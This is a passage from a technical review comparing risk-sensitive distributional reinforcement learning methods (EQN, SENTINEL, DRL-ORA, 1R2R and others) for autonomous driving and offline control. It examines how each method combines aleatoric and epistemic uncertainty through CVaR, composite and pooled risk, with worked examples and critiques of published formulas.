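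The same reasoning applies to the aleatoric limit, although Hoel and colleagues consider it an advantage that the limit can be adjusted after training. EQN learns the return distribution of a policy that has no fallback. In the example, the later gamble gives continuing a variance of 9, so a limit of 4 would make the check fail in the first state, even though the agent could still avoid the gamble in the second. The truck may therefore stop earlier than it needs to, which could explain part of the long crossing times under strict limits.

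Training separately for each α does not completely solve the problem either. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that methods of this type learn a policy that is optimal neither for static CVaR, which measures the return of the whole episode, nor for nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) draws the same distinction between whole-trajectory and per-step risk. To maximise static CVaR, an agent generally has to account for the rewards it has already received, because the same gamble can be acceptable after a gain and too dangerous after a loss. An IQN that considers only the current state cannot do this. Its low collision rates in the truck tests are valid measurements, but they do not show that it found the best policy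 for its chosen α.

### Asking an expert when uncertain

A recent driving study uses the two uncertainties during training as well. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) let a simulated car request help from an expert when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is high. The expert, a rule-based driver with complete information about the traffic, is available only in training, and the car learns from the expert's actions together with its own. The car works from camera images and laser scans, whereas Hoel's truck receives the exact positions and speeds of visible vehicles.

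The agent is again an ensemble of implicit quantile networks, whose members share their lower layers. Its epistemic measures detect disagreement about spread, which EQN's measure misses. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between two members' values for the same quantile. If one member predicts −1 or +1 and another predicts −3 or +3, the distance is 2. The other version calculates each member's CVaR and takes the variance across members. At α = 0.5, the two CVaRs are −1 and −3, so their variance is 1. Both versions average the result over all available actions. The aleatoric measure is the variance of the averaged quantiles in the lower tail only, so a chance of an unusually good outcome does not trigger a request.

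Abouelazm and colleagues also set the limits differently. They compare each uncertainty with a chosen percentile of its own recent values, so the limits adjust as the agent learns and do not depend on the scale of the rewards. Nobody has to guess a suitable variance in advance. But a percentile mainly controls how often the agent asks for advice rather than how uncertain it must be to ask. Even a well-trained agent will exceed the 90th percentile of its recent uncertainty about a tenth of the time, so a separate budget limits the total amount of advice.

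Each agent was trained three times and tested at unseen intersections without traffic lights. The best version used the CVaR measure, allowed advice for up to half of training, and alternated five steps of following the expert with at least five steps of driving alone. It completed 73.5% of test drives at 75% of maximum traffic density, compared with 67.0% for a plain IQN, and 60.7% at full density, compared with 55.3%. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. When advice lasted only one step at a time, the success rates at the two densities were 67.3% and 52.7%, no better than without an expert, so timing the requests by uncertainty was not enough to help. The rates were lower still when one-step advice was allowed for up to 75% of training. The study did not compare its triggers with advice at random moments, or test either uncertainty as the only trigger, so it is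 unclear how much each contributed.

Abouelazm and colleagues also tested aleatoric uncertainty as a guard after training, much like EQN's aleatoric limit. The car braked to a stop whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. The guard helped most in the densest traffic. For the agent with the CVaR measure, it raised success from 60.7% to 67.2% at full density and from 73.5% to 76.1% in lighter traffic. With the Wasserstein measure, the guarded agent reached 67.8% at full density, compared with 60.6% for the best unguarded version, but did slightly worse in lighter traffic, at 71.4% against 72.6%. The guard's effect on collisions is unknown, because the published failure rate combines collisions with timeouts and leaving the road, and a car that stops more often could have fewer collisions but more timeouts. They did not test an epistemic guard like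 the one that protected EQN's truck from unfamiliar traffic.

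## SENTINEL: a risk measure within members and another across them

EQN checks randomness and disagreement separately, so the engineer has to choose a limit for each. SENTINEL, which Eriksson and colleagues presented at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, combines them into a single score for each action. Every member of its ensemble predicts a return distribution, and one risk measure turns each distribution into a number. A second risk measure combines these numbers into the score. The agent takes the action with the highest score and has no fallback policy.

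### Composite risk and distortion functions

Eriksson and colleagues call this two-stage score composite risk. If θ stands for a candidate environment and β for the agent's belief about which candidate is real, then

composite risk = ρ_E( ρ_A(Z | θ) | β )

The inner measure, ρ_A, assigns a risk score to the random return Z within one candidate. The outer measure, ρ_E, treats those scores as uncertain and measures risk across the candidates. Each ensemble member represents one candidate, so with K members ρ_E acts on K scores.

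A distortion function specifies each risk measure by changing how much weight each outcome gets. The function g takes a cumulative probability u between 0 and 1 and returns another, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If q(u) is the u-quantile of the return, the risk measure is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ q(u) dg(u)

The risk measure is a weighted average of the returns, sorted from worst to best. Each return's weight is the amount by which g rises over that return's share of the probability. For CVaR at level α, g(u) = min(u/α, 1). With four equally likely returns and α = 0.5, g rises from 0 to 0.5 over the worst return and from 0.5 to 1 over the second worst, then stays flat, so those two returns each get a weight of one half and the others get none. If g(u) = u, the measure is the ordinary mean.

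The version of g that Eriksson and colleagues give for CVaR suits losses, where high values are bad. Applied literally to returns at α = 0.25, it would average the best 75% of outcomes and make the agent optimistic. They also define CVaR in words as the expectation over the worst returns, which matches the cautious version above.

SENTINEL proves that composite risk is coherent whenever both of its parts are. The proof applies each axiom to the inner measure and then to the outer one. For the axiom about sums, the inner measure's coherence means that within each candidate environment, the return X + Y scores at least as much as X and Y scored separately and added. The outer measure preserves this ordering because it is monotonic, and its own axiom about sums then gives the same inequality for the composite score. For scaling, doubling every return doubles each inner score and therefore the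 outer one. An engineer can therefore use one coherent measure for randomness and a different one for missing data, and the composite will still satisfy the axioms.

Before SENTINEL, Qian, Wang and Wen (2015) had already placed one risk measure inside another in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*. The inner measure covers the randomness under given model parameters, and the outer measure covers a Bayesian posterior over those parameters. They studied a version with CVaR at both levels and tested it on portfolio selection. They also showed that older methods, including robust (worst-case) optimisation, are special cases of their framework. When Eriksson and colleagues describe composite risk as novel, that can therefore apply only to its use with ensembles in distributional reinforcement learning.

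### Averaged risk as a special case

If the outer measure is a mean, composite risk becomes averaged risk, which Eriksson and colleagues call "additive". CVaR across members averages only the lowest scores, so composite risk with an outer CVaR never exceeds averaged risk. At levels below 1, the two are equal only when all members have the same score. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from this result that additive approaches, such as the one in UA-DQN, are less sensitive to epistemic uncertainty.

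That conclusion depends on what counts as additive. Averaged risk has no penalty for disagreement, because the proof weights the candidate environments by their unadjusted probabilities. An additive score would add averaged risk to a separate epistemic term, such as CVaR across the members' mean returns. Eriksson and colleagues define epistemic risk this way when they introduce it on its own, but they did not test such a sum.

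The following example uses four members and two actions, with CVaR at 0.25 both within and across members. Each member predicts four equally likely returns, so its CVaR is the lowest of its four returns.

| Member | Overtake | Mean | CVaR | Stay behind | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 12, 14, 14 | 12 | 8 | 4, 8, 10, 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7, 11, 13, 13 | 11 | 7 | 5, 9, 11, 11 | 9 | 5 |
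| 3 | 9, 13, 15, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4, 8, 10, 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | −4, 6, 7, 7 | 4 | −4 | 3, 7, 9, 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Average of members | | 10 | 5 | | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest member | | 4 | −4 | | 7 | 3 |

A risk-neutral ensemble overtakes, because overtaking scores 10 and staying behind scores 8. Averaged risk also favors overtaking, by 5 to 4. For composite risk, each of the four members carries a quarter of the probability, so the worst quarter is the worst member. Overtaking then scores −4 and staying behind scores 3, so the agent stays behind.

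A truly additive score would make the same choice. Taking the mean of the members' average CVaR and the lowest member mean gives (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 for overtaking and (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 for staying behind. The example therefore shows the value of some penalty for disagreement, but not of nesting one risk measure inside the other.

Four members also describe the tail only coarsely. At every α from 0.25 down to zero, the outer measure equals the worst member's score, so an engineer cannot make it more cautious by lowering α below 0.25. That score is a noisy estimate of the true CVaR and, on average, too optimistic. If the members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of four lies on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR at 0.25 lies 1.27 below. The lowest score also varies between ensembles, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the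 same scale. With eight members, the average of the two lowest would lie about 1.14 below the mean, which is closer to the true value.

### How SENTINEL-K learns and acts

The K in SENTINEL-K is the number of members, which is four in nearly all the experiments. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent stores each new experience and draws a random mask for it. The mask gives each member access to the experience with probability one third, independently of the others.
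2. Each member, a categorical network like C51, predicts a histogram of returns for every action. The histogram has 51 fixed values, which run from 0 to 40 in the highway test.
3. The agent computes the inner risk measure from each histogram, weights the members, and applies the outer risk measure across them.
4. It takes the action with the highest score. According to the listed settings, it also takes some actions at random, and the share of these falls from 100% at the start to 1% on the highway.
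5. At scheduled steps, the members train on their own stored experiences. For the next state in each experience, the agent finds the action with the highest composite score. Each member then moves its predicted distribution towards the reward plus the discounted distribution for that action.

Step 5 uses target networks, which are copies that change less often than the networks in training and so keep the targets steady. Each member has its own target network, so disagreement about a later state can pass back to earlier states, as in EQN. All members also learn the returns of the same cautious policy, which avoids the mistake that Hoel and colleagues found when an engineer lowers α only after training.

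With four members, each experience has a (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, chance of reaching none of them, in which case the ensemble learns nothing from it. SENTINEL also lacks EQN's prior functions, so if no crash has yet occurred in some situation, all four members may predict that it is safe. The outer risk measure then has no disagreement to act on.

### Two problems with the member weights

Eriksson and colleagues do not treat the members equally. They adapt Follow The Regularised Leader, a method from online learning that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller losses. As the agent does not know the true return distribution, they use each member's distance from the ensemble average as a stand-in for its loss. The distance, lᵢ, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The printed weight of member i is

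wᵢ = exp(λ lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ lⱼ)

The stated aim is to reduce the influence of members that are too optimistic or too pessimistic. This formula does the opposite, because a larger distance gives a larger weight. A minus sign in front of λ would produce the intended behaviour.

An example in the appendix has the same problem. It uses three normal distributions at distances of 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74 from their average. With λ = 1, Eriksson and colleagues get weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34, so the distribution farthest from the average has the most influence. With the minus sign, the weights would be 0.41, 0.27 and 0.32. They also say that a very large λ puts all the weight on the second distribution, which they call the most similar to the average, although their own figures show it is the least similar. It is unclear from the paper alone which sign the experiments used.

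The other problem is that the agent in the pseudocode multiplies each member's value by its weight before applying the outer risk measure, when the weights should act as probabilities. Suppose all four members give one action a CVaR of 20, but their distributions differ in shape and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the lowest is 2. If all four give another action a CVaR of 12 with equal weights, every product is 3. The agent picks the second action, although every member scores the first one higher. This violates monotonicity, so the coherence theorem does not cover the procedure.

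If the weights were used as probabilities, they would determine how much each member contributes to the worst quarter. In the overtaking example, suppose member 4 has weight 0.1 and the others have 0.3 each. The worst quarter then contains all of member 4's weight and 0.15 from member 2, the next lowest. The score is (0.1 × −4 + 0.15 × 7)/0.25 = 2.6 instead of −4.

Even this corrected version has a drawback for safety. A member far from the average may be badly trained, or it may be the only one whose data included the crash. Reducing its weight makes the ensemble more stable but also removes some of the disagreement that the outer measure is meant to detect.

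### Crashes on a simulated highway

The main experiment uses a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars. The reward depends partly on speed and on keeping to the right lane. An episode ends after 40 time steps or when any vehicle crashes. Eriksson and colleagues ran each agent 20 times for 100,000 steps, according to the text and the list of settings, although the caption of the crash plot gives a million steps. The table shows averages over the runs, with the standard error for crashes.

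| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 ± 14 |
| Single categorical network | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 ± 150 |
| SENTINEL-4, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| SENTINEL-4, averaged risk | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL-4, composite risk | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |

The composite-risk agent had the fewest crashes and the highest mean return. Fewer crashes go with higher returns in this simulator because its reward penalises unsafe driving. The crashes occurred during learning, including the early phase when agents act mostly at random. Episodes last at most 40 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps has at least 2,500 episodes, and the composite-risk agent crashed in at most about 14% of them.

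Replacing the single network with a risk-neutral ensemble of four accounted for part of the improvement. It lowered crashes by 26%, from 840 to 617, though given the standard errors, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Composite risk lowered crashes by a further 45%, to 341, a difference of about 2.5 times its standard error. A run took about ten hours with the ensemble, compared with three for the single network.

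Averaged risk did not help. It led to 646 crashes, compared with 617 for the risk-neutral ensemble, and the gap is far smaller than its standard error. Caution about randomness made no visible difference inside the ensemble, and the benefit appeared only when the agent was also cautious about disagreement among members. Eriksson and colleagues did not test an agent that uses mean returns within members and CVaR across them. If such an agent did as well as composite risk, the inner measure would be unnecessary on this highway. They also did not try averaged risk at a level below 0.25, which would show whether more caution of any kind has the same effect.

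The inner measure may also have been computed from inaccurate return distributions. In the audit of arcade games described earlier, Prasad checked whether the CVaR of a trained C51 network identified the safer of two actions, using 14 to 18 states per game in which the true risks clearly differed. CVaR at 0.1 picked the safer action in 28% to 65% of these states, depending on the game, while choosing the action with the higher mean did so in 56% to 71%. Training a similar network, QR-DQN, to maximise CVaR did not make its risk predictions more accurate. Prasad lists SENTINEL among the methods that this audit could now evaluate, but did not test composite risk.

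The comparison with UA-DQN is weak evidence about additive scores, because UA-DQN seeks out unfamiliar actions and will tend to crash more during training than an agent that avoids them.

Eriksson and colleagues use the number of crashes as a proxy for epistemic risk, but a crash can also result from bad luck in a situation the agent knows well. A more direct test would count crashes in unfamiliar situations separately, as Hoel and colleagues did.

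### Tests on CartPole and on a mixture of normal distributions

To show that other risk measures fit the framework, Eriksson and colleagues used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. They compared four pairs of measures: CVaR on both levels, the Wang measure on both levels, and the two combinations of CVaR with standard deviation. The Wang measure distorts probabilities by shifting them along the scale of a normal distribution. The number of falls was similar for all four pairs.

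The SENTINEL paper treats standard deviation as a coherent risk measure, but standard deviation fails two of the axioms the paper lists. Adding 5 to every return leaves it unchanged instead of raising it by 5, and an action that never does worse than another can still have a larger or smaller spread. The theorem therefore does not apply to two of the four pairs. CartPole is also an easy test for the inner measure, because the cart and pole follow fixed equations and nearly all the uncertainty comes from lack of experience.

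Eriksson and colleagues used the same task to test the weights, trying λ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 4.6. Small values amount to equal weights, and large ones put nearly all the weight on a single member. The fewest falls and the steadiest results came with λ = 1. This result supports λ = 1 as a setting but, given the doubt about the formula, does not show why it works. Eriksson and colleagues also describe the agent in this experiment inconsistently, as using CVaR on both levels in the text but as risk-neutral in the plot's caption.

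A risk-neutral agent fell less often with a larger ensemble, averaging 5,332 falls with one member, 4,358 with four and 3,533 with eight. Eight members took about 35 times as long to run as one, so Eriksson and colleagues chose four as a compromise. They also checked the members' predictions in a small environment with a known return distribution, and the ensemble fitted that distribution well after 5,000 data points.

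The last test involves no learning. Eriksson and colleagues mixed 100 normal distributions with random means, variances and weights. They compared the mixture's CVaR with composite risk and averaged risk at the same level, and repeated this 100 times. Averaged risk was too optimistic, most clearly at levels of 0.5 and below. Composite risk came closer to the mixture's CVaR, and they conclude that it estimates the total risk more accurately.

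This result does not hold for every mixture. If the components have the same standard deviation σ and their means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the mixture's CVaR lies below the overall mean by an amount proportional to √(σ² + s²). For composite risk the amount is proportional to σ + s, and for averaged risk to σ. When σ and s are equal, composite risk is too pessimistic and averaged risk is closer to the mixture's CVaR. For other mixtures, composite risk can be too optimistic. An agent can calculate the mixture's CVaR, which is pooled risk, directly from its ensemble, so it does not need to approximate it with composite risk.

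### Adapting caution across members during training

SENTINEL keeps its risk levels fixed, although members should disagree less as data accumulate. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent adjust the outer risk level as it learns. Its framework allows a risk measure both within and across members, but all its experiments use the plain mean within members. They therefore test only the epistemic part of composite risk, a case the highway experiment left out.

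DRL-ORA, short for distributional reinforcement learning with online risk adaptation, chooses a CVaR level between 0.1 and 1 for each state and action. It measures how much the CVaR across members changed from one update to the next, and picks the level with the smallest total of these changes so far, after a small random adjustment. Wu and colleagues prove that the average gap between this rule and the best fixed level shrinks towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

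The best level in this sense is the most stable one, which may not be the safest. Suppose four members value an action at −4, 7, 8 and 9, and an update raises the first value to 2. The score rises from −4 to 2 at level 0.25, but only from 5 to 6.5 at level 1. The rule therefore favours level 1, which is the plain mean, although the lowest member's value was the one that indicated danger.

Wu and colleagues motivate their method with the idea that an agent should start cautiously and relax as it gains experience. However, their algorithm starts every action at the highest, least cautious level. In two of their three types of task, the level stayed high at first and fell only after the members' disagreement had grown. Such an agent takes the most risk when it has the least experience, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical machine.

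They tested it on a simulated miniature drone that has to reach a target among obstacles. The table gives success and collision rates over 500 test flights. TOP (Tactical Optimism and Pessimism) is an earlier method that chooses among a few preset levels of caution based on the rewards they bring.

| Agent | 2 obstacles | 6 obstacles | 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, trained on the mean | 88 / 4 | 74 / 10 | 52 / 25 |
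| TOP | 90 / 1 | 78 / 5 | 60 / 26 |
| DRL-ORA with CVaR | 92 / 6 | 81 / 13 | 64 / 28 |

DRL-ORA reached the target most often of the three, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the others. But it also collided most often at every obstacle density. With six obstacles, it collided in 13% of flights, compared with 5% for TOP, a gap too large to be chance in 500 flights. DRL-ORA's lead over TOP in reaching the target, 81% to 78%, could be chance. TOP would be the better choice for a drone that breaks on impact.

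The other tests measured reward, and DRL-ORA earned more than TOP and another adaptive method on CartPole, three Atari games and the knapsack packing problem. In the knapsack problem, which has no randomness, fixing the outer level at 1 slowed early learning, so the adaptive level contributed. Changing the ensemble from 2 to 32 members on CartPole made no consistent difference, unlike in the SENTINEL experiments, though Wu and colleagues ran each size only three times.

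### Nested risk in later work

Several later methods keep an inner CVaR but replace the outer risk measure with the worst case across members. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) does this for a safety constraint. A control barrier function is a condition that keeps a machine within a set of safe states, and the method adjusts the function's settings as conditions change. An ensemble predicts the risk of each candidate setting. The method first discards predictions with too much epistemic uncertainty. For the rest, it computes the CVaR of each member's prediction and accepts a setting only if the highest CVaR is below a threshold.

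With four equally weighted members, the worst-member rule is the same calculation as SENTINEL's at 0.25. Here it is used as a constraint, which can reject every action, whereas SENTINEL always picks the best-scoring action, even if all of them are dangerous. The initial filter also compensates for the worst-member rule's assumption that at least one member is pessimistic enough.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* generalises SAC-N, an older algorithm that uses the lowest value among N networks. These values are mean returns, so the method accounts for the risk from missing data but not the risk from randomness.

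*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same choice but uses a belief over transition probabilities instead of an ensemble. It takes the mean within each candidate environment and CVaR across them, the reverse of averaged risk. The gap between the cautious value and the true one shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, without a rule for adjusting α. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the gap to about a tenth.

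An agent can also apply a composite measure at every step instead of once to the whole return. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit the composite framework to Qian and colleagues and extend it to decisions over time. At each step, their agent measures the risk of the immediate cost plus the future risk, first under each candidate model and then across the models, using its current belief about them. It updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every observation.

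This nesting removes an inconsistency that can arise when a risk measure is applied to the whole return, where a plan that looked best at the start no longer looks best halfway through. It also lets the agent account for what it will learn later, because the policy depends on the belief as well as the state, whereas SENTINEL's policy depends on the state alone. Ma and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the agent's values and policy converge to the true optimum as data accumulate. In a betting problem, their method's results varied less than those of a standard risk-averse model and a worst-case model, especially when there were few past records to learn from. They use explicit probability models, not neural ensembles.

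Other recent work still keeps disagreement out of the main score. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains a driving agent with an ensemble of distributional networks and chooses its policy by CVaR. It uses both the members' disagreement and the variance of their predictions to adjust a slack term, an allowance in the controller's calculations. This approach is closer to EQN's separate checks than to composite risk.

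*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) isolates the effect of the epistemic part in a small grid. A car has to reach a target, and the short route passes through a hazardous cell that the agent has observed only k times. One agent fits a single model to the data and minimises risk as measured by CVaR. The other applies the same CVaR objective to a credal set, which is a set of distributions that are all plausible given the data. While k is small, the single-model agent takes the short route and crashes. The credal agent always avoids it, at first because it has too little data about the cell and later because it has enough to estimate that the risk of a crash is high. The agents differ only in how they represent missing data, so this must explain the difference in safety. SENTINEL's highway test cannot separate the causes as clearly, but the grid is far simpler than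 a highway and uses no neural ensemble.

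## 1R2R: one risk measure over the pooled ensemble

EQN and SENTINEL collect data while they learn, so their agents can eventually find out whether an unfamiliar action is safe. An offline agent cannot do this because it learns from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an older controller, and tries nothing in the real environment until training is over. Offline learning suits tasks in which exploration is dangerous or expensive, but more training does not reduce the agent's epistemic uncertainty. This removes one of the main reasons for treating missing data differently from randomness. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, published at NeurIPS 2023, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) propose that a single aversion to bad outcomes can handle both. Their algorithm, 1R2R, applies one risk measure to the pooled predictions of an ensemble.

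### Why offline agents need to avoid gaps in the data

A model-based agent fits a model of the environment to the dataset and trains its policy on experience that the model generates. Where the dataset has gaps, the model will be wrong, and some of its errors will make an action look better than it is. A policy trained to maximise predicted return tends to choose such actions, and the agent collects no new real experience to correct the errors. Researchers call the underlying problem distributional shift, because the policy moves to states and actions unlike those in the dataset.

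Two offline algorithms from 2021, ORAAC and CODAC, handle the two uncertainties separately. ORAAC avoids gaps in the data by keeping its policy close to the recorded behaviour, and CODAC does so by lowering its predicted returns for actions outside the dataset. Both handle randomness by learning a return distribution and optimising a risk measure such as CVaR. 1R2R uses one risk measure for both uncertainties. When ensemble members disagree about an action, their pooled predictions are widely spread, and the risk measure penalises that spread just as it penalises noise.

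Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which the action is a number and the reward is random. An agent that maximises the mean prediction picks 1, which lies outside the data. Among the actions the data cover, 0.4 has the highest mean, but its outcomes vary widely. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.1 picks −0.35, where data are plentiful and outcomes vary little.

The idea grew out of earlier work on agents that update a belief about their environment as they act. Rigter's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), describes using one CVaR for both uncertainties in that setting. The thesis contrasts this with robust methods, which plan for the worst environment in a set of plausible ones. Robust methods usually consider the mean return in each environment and so ignore randomness, which is reasonable if the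 policy will run many times and luck averages out. They can also give up a lot of performance to guard against one very unlikely environment.

### How 1R2R trains a policy

CVaR has a second definition that makes the algorithm easier to follow. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. The lowest mean that the adversary can reach is CVaR at α. With ten equally likely outcomes and α = 0.5, for example, the adversary can at most double each probability, so it puts 0.2 on each of the five worst outcomes and nothing on the rest. 1R2R uses this reweighting to generate pessimistic experience:

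1. Seven neural networks learn from the dataset to predict the next state and reward as a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The five that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions become the ensemble, and each gets the same probability.
2. The agent starts an imagined trajectory from a state in the dataset and chooses an action with its current policy.
3. It draws ten candidate next states from the mixture of the five members' predictions.
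4. It scores each candidate with its value function and shifts probability towards the candidates with low values, as the adversary would.
5. It draws one candidate with the new probabilities, stores this step as synthetic experience, and continues for one or five steps in total.
6. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together, trains on batches that are half real and half synthetic.

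If the ten candidates have similar values, the reweighting changes little. If they differ, the reweighting makes the imagined trajectories worse than the average prediction, so the value function learns a low value for the action and the policy avoids it. This happens whether the candidates differ because each member predicts noisy outcomes or because the members predict steady outcomes but disagree with each other.

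The reweighting is often mild. At α = 0.9, which Rigter and colleagues used for 15 of their 26 datasets, it discards only the best of the ten candidates. They also tested the Wang risk measure, which gradually lowers the weight of good outcomes instead of removing them.

For Gaussian predictions they calculate the penalty exactly. Let σ_A be the standard deviation within each member (aleatoric), σ_E the standard deviation of the members' means (epistemic), and K the rate at which value changes with the next state. The CVaR of the next state's value then lies below its mean by

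|K| × c × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where c depends only on α and is about 1.755 at α = 0.1. Either kind of uncertainty increases the penalty. The factor K means that uncertainty about something irrelevant to the task, such as a part of the state that does not affect value, costs nothing. A penalty on the members' disagreement about the state itself would lack this property.

### Static and dynamic risk

Step 4 applies the risk measure to every transition. This makes 1R2R's objective a dynamic risk measure, whereas a static risk measure applies once, to the return of a whole episode. With ρ for the risk measure, the two are

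static risk = ρ(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

dynamic risk = R₀ + ρ(γR₁ + ρ(γ²R₂ + …))

Static risk is easier to interpret, but an agent that uses it can reverse its preferences. *Stochastic Programming of Time-Consistent Extensions of AVaR* (Densing, 2014) gives a small example with two plans. Each has four equally likely outcomes, and halfway through, the agent receives good or bad news that rules out two of them.

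| Plan | Outcomes after good news | Outcomes after bad news | Static CVaR at 0.5, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5 | 0, −2 | −1 |
| Y | 4, 4 | 3, −3 | 0 |

At the start, Y has the higher CVaR, so the agent prefers it. But X scores higher after both good news (5 against 4) and bad news (−2 against −3), so the agent will come to prefer X whatever happens. Dynamic risk is calculated backwards from these later scores. X gets the lower of 5 and −2, and Y gets the lower of 4 and −3, so X is better from the start. This consistency lets the agent learn values one step at a time with a version of Bellman's equation, which is not possible in general for static CVaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines the limits of one way of breaking static CVaR into steps.

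The disadvantage of dynamic risk is that its penalty adds up over the steps. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an independent random amount with standard deviation 1 to the return. The total has a standard deviation of only 10, because good and bad luck partly cancel, so static CVaR at 0.1 is about 18 below the mean. Dynamic risk subtracts 1.755 at every step, for a total of about 176.

The same accumulation can be appropriate for missing data. Suppose the steps are not random, but every step adds the same fixed amount, and the members' estimates of that amount have a standard deviation of 1. An error in the amount repeats 100 times, so the total has a standard deviation of 100 and static CVaR is also about 176 below the mean. 1R2R draws from the whole mixture at each step, which treats a persistent error as fresh noise, but penalising every step makes up for this. In this example, dynamic risk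 gives the right penalty for ignorance but ten times the static penalty for noise. This supports Rigter and colleagues' argument that dynamic risk suits offline learning because it discourages the policy from leaving the data at any step, and it fits their warning that dynamic risk can be too conservative.

### Averaged, pooled and composite risk compared

The Gaussian formula shows how far averaged and composite risk can lie from pooled risk, the standard in SENTINEL's mixture test. With σ_A = 3, σ_E = 4 and α = 0.1, averaged risk uses only σ_A = 3, pooled risk uses √(9 + 16) = 5, and composite risk uses 3 + 4 = 7. Multiplying these by 1.755 gives penalties of about 5.3, 8.8 and 12.3. The table lists these as scores for an action with a mean return of zero, followed by two examples in which each ensemble has two members with equally likely returns.

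| Predictions | α | Averaged | Pooled | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, spreads 3 and 4 | 0.1 | −5.3 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| {0, 2} and {6, 10} | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| {0, 10, 10, 10} and {5, 5, 5, 5} | 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |

In the second row, the members' CVaRs are 0 and 6, which average 3. The worst half of the pooled returns is 0 and 2, which average 1. Composite risk is the lower of the two CVaRs, 0, so it is again the most cautious.

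The last row breaks this pattern. The worst half of the first member's returns is 0 and 10, so its CVaR is 5, the same as the second member's. The outer measure uses only these two scores, and because they are equal it adds no penalty, although the members' forecasts are completely different. Pooled risk is computed directly from the eight returns, whose worst half is the 0 and three of the 5s, with an average of 3.75. The inner CVaR has to cover half of the first member's probability, so it averages the 0 with a 10, while pooled risk averages the 0 with returns from the other member.

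As noted earlier, composite risk never exceeds averaged risk. Two further relations always hold, and both follow from the adversary's limits:

- For pooled risk, the adversary may multiply the probability of any return by up to 1/α. For averaged risk it has the same limit but must also leave each member's total probability unchanged. An extra restriction cannot help the adversary, so averaged risk is never below pooled risk.
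- For composite risk, the adversary may multiply a member's probability by up to 1/α, and then the probability of each return within that member by up to 1/α again. No return's probability grows by more than 1/α² overall, so composite risk is never below pooled CVaR at α².

In the Gaussian example, pooled CVaR at 0.01 is 13.3 below the mean, while composite risk with both levels at 0.1 is 12.3 below it.

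Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, published these bounds for risks that unfold over two periods. Their results apply to an ensemble if the first period determines which member is right and the second determines the outcome. Their inequalities are reversed because they work with costs. They also prove that, for nested CVaRs at levels α₁ and α₂, the guarantee holds for pooled CVaR at level α₁α₂ or lower, but at no higher level, so α² is the best possible level when both nested levels are α. Xin and Shapiro (2012), in *Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures*, discuss lower and upper bounds for a wider class of risk measures.

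Nesting a risk measure inside itself does not always increase caution, although practitioners often assume it does. Iancu and colleagues show this with a counterexample much like the last row of the table. They also show that taking the worst return within each member, then CVaR at α across members, is always at least as cautious as pooled CVaR at α. This combination gives 0 in the last row. The reverse combination, CVaR within members and then the worst case across them, has no such guarantee and gives 5. Several later methods that build on nested risk, including the one for control barrier functions, use the reverse combination, so they can be less cautious than pooled risk even though they rely on the worst member.

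Iancu and colleagues extend the α² bound to more than two periods. CVaR at α applied at each of T steps is never more cautious than a static CVaR at α^T. At α = 0.9 and 50 steps, the bound is a static CVaR at about 0.005, so discarding only the best tenth of outcomes at each step can still produce an extremely cautious policy.

Pooled risk is also less sensitive than composite risk to small disagreements between ensemble members. If σ_A is 3 and σ_E rises from 0 to 1, the pooled penalty at α = 0.1 grows by about 0.3, compared with 1.8 for composite risk. In a noisy environment, pooled risk therefore increases little with missing data until the disagreement is about as large as the noise.

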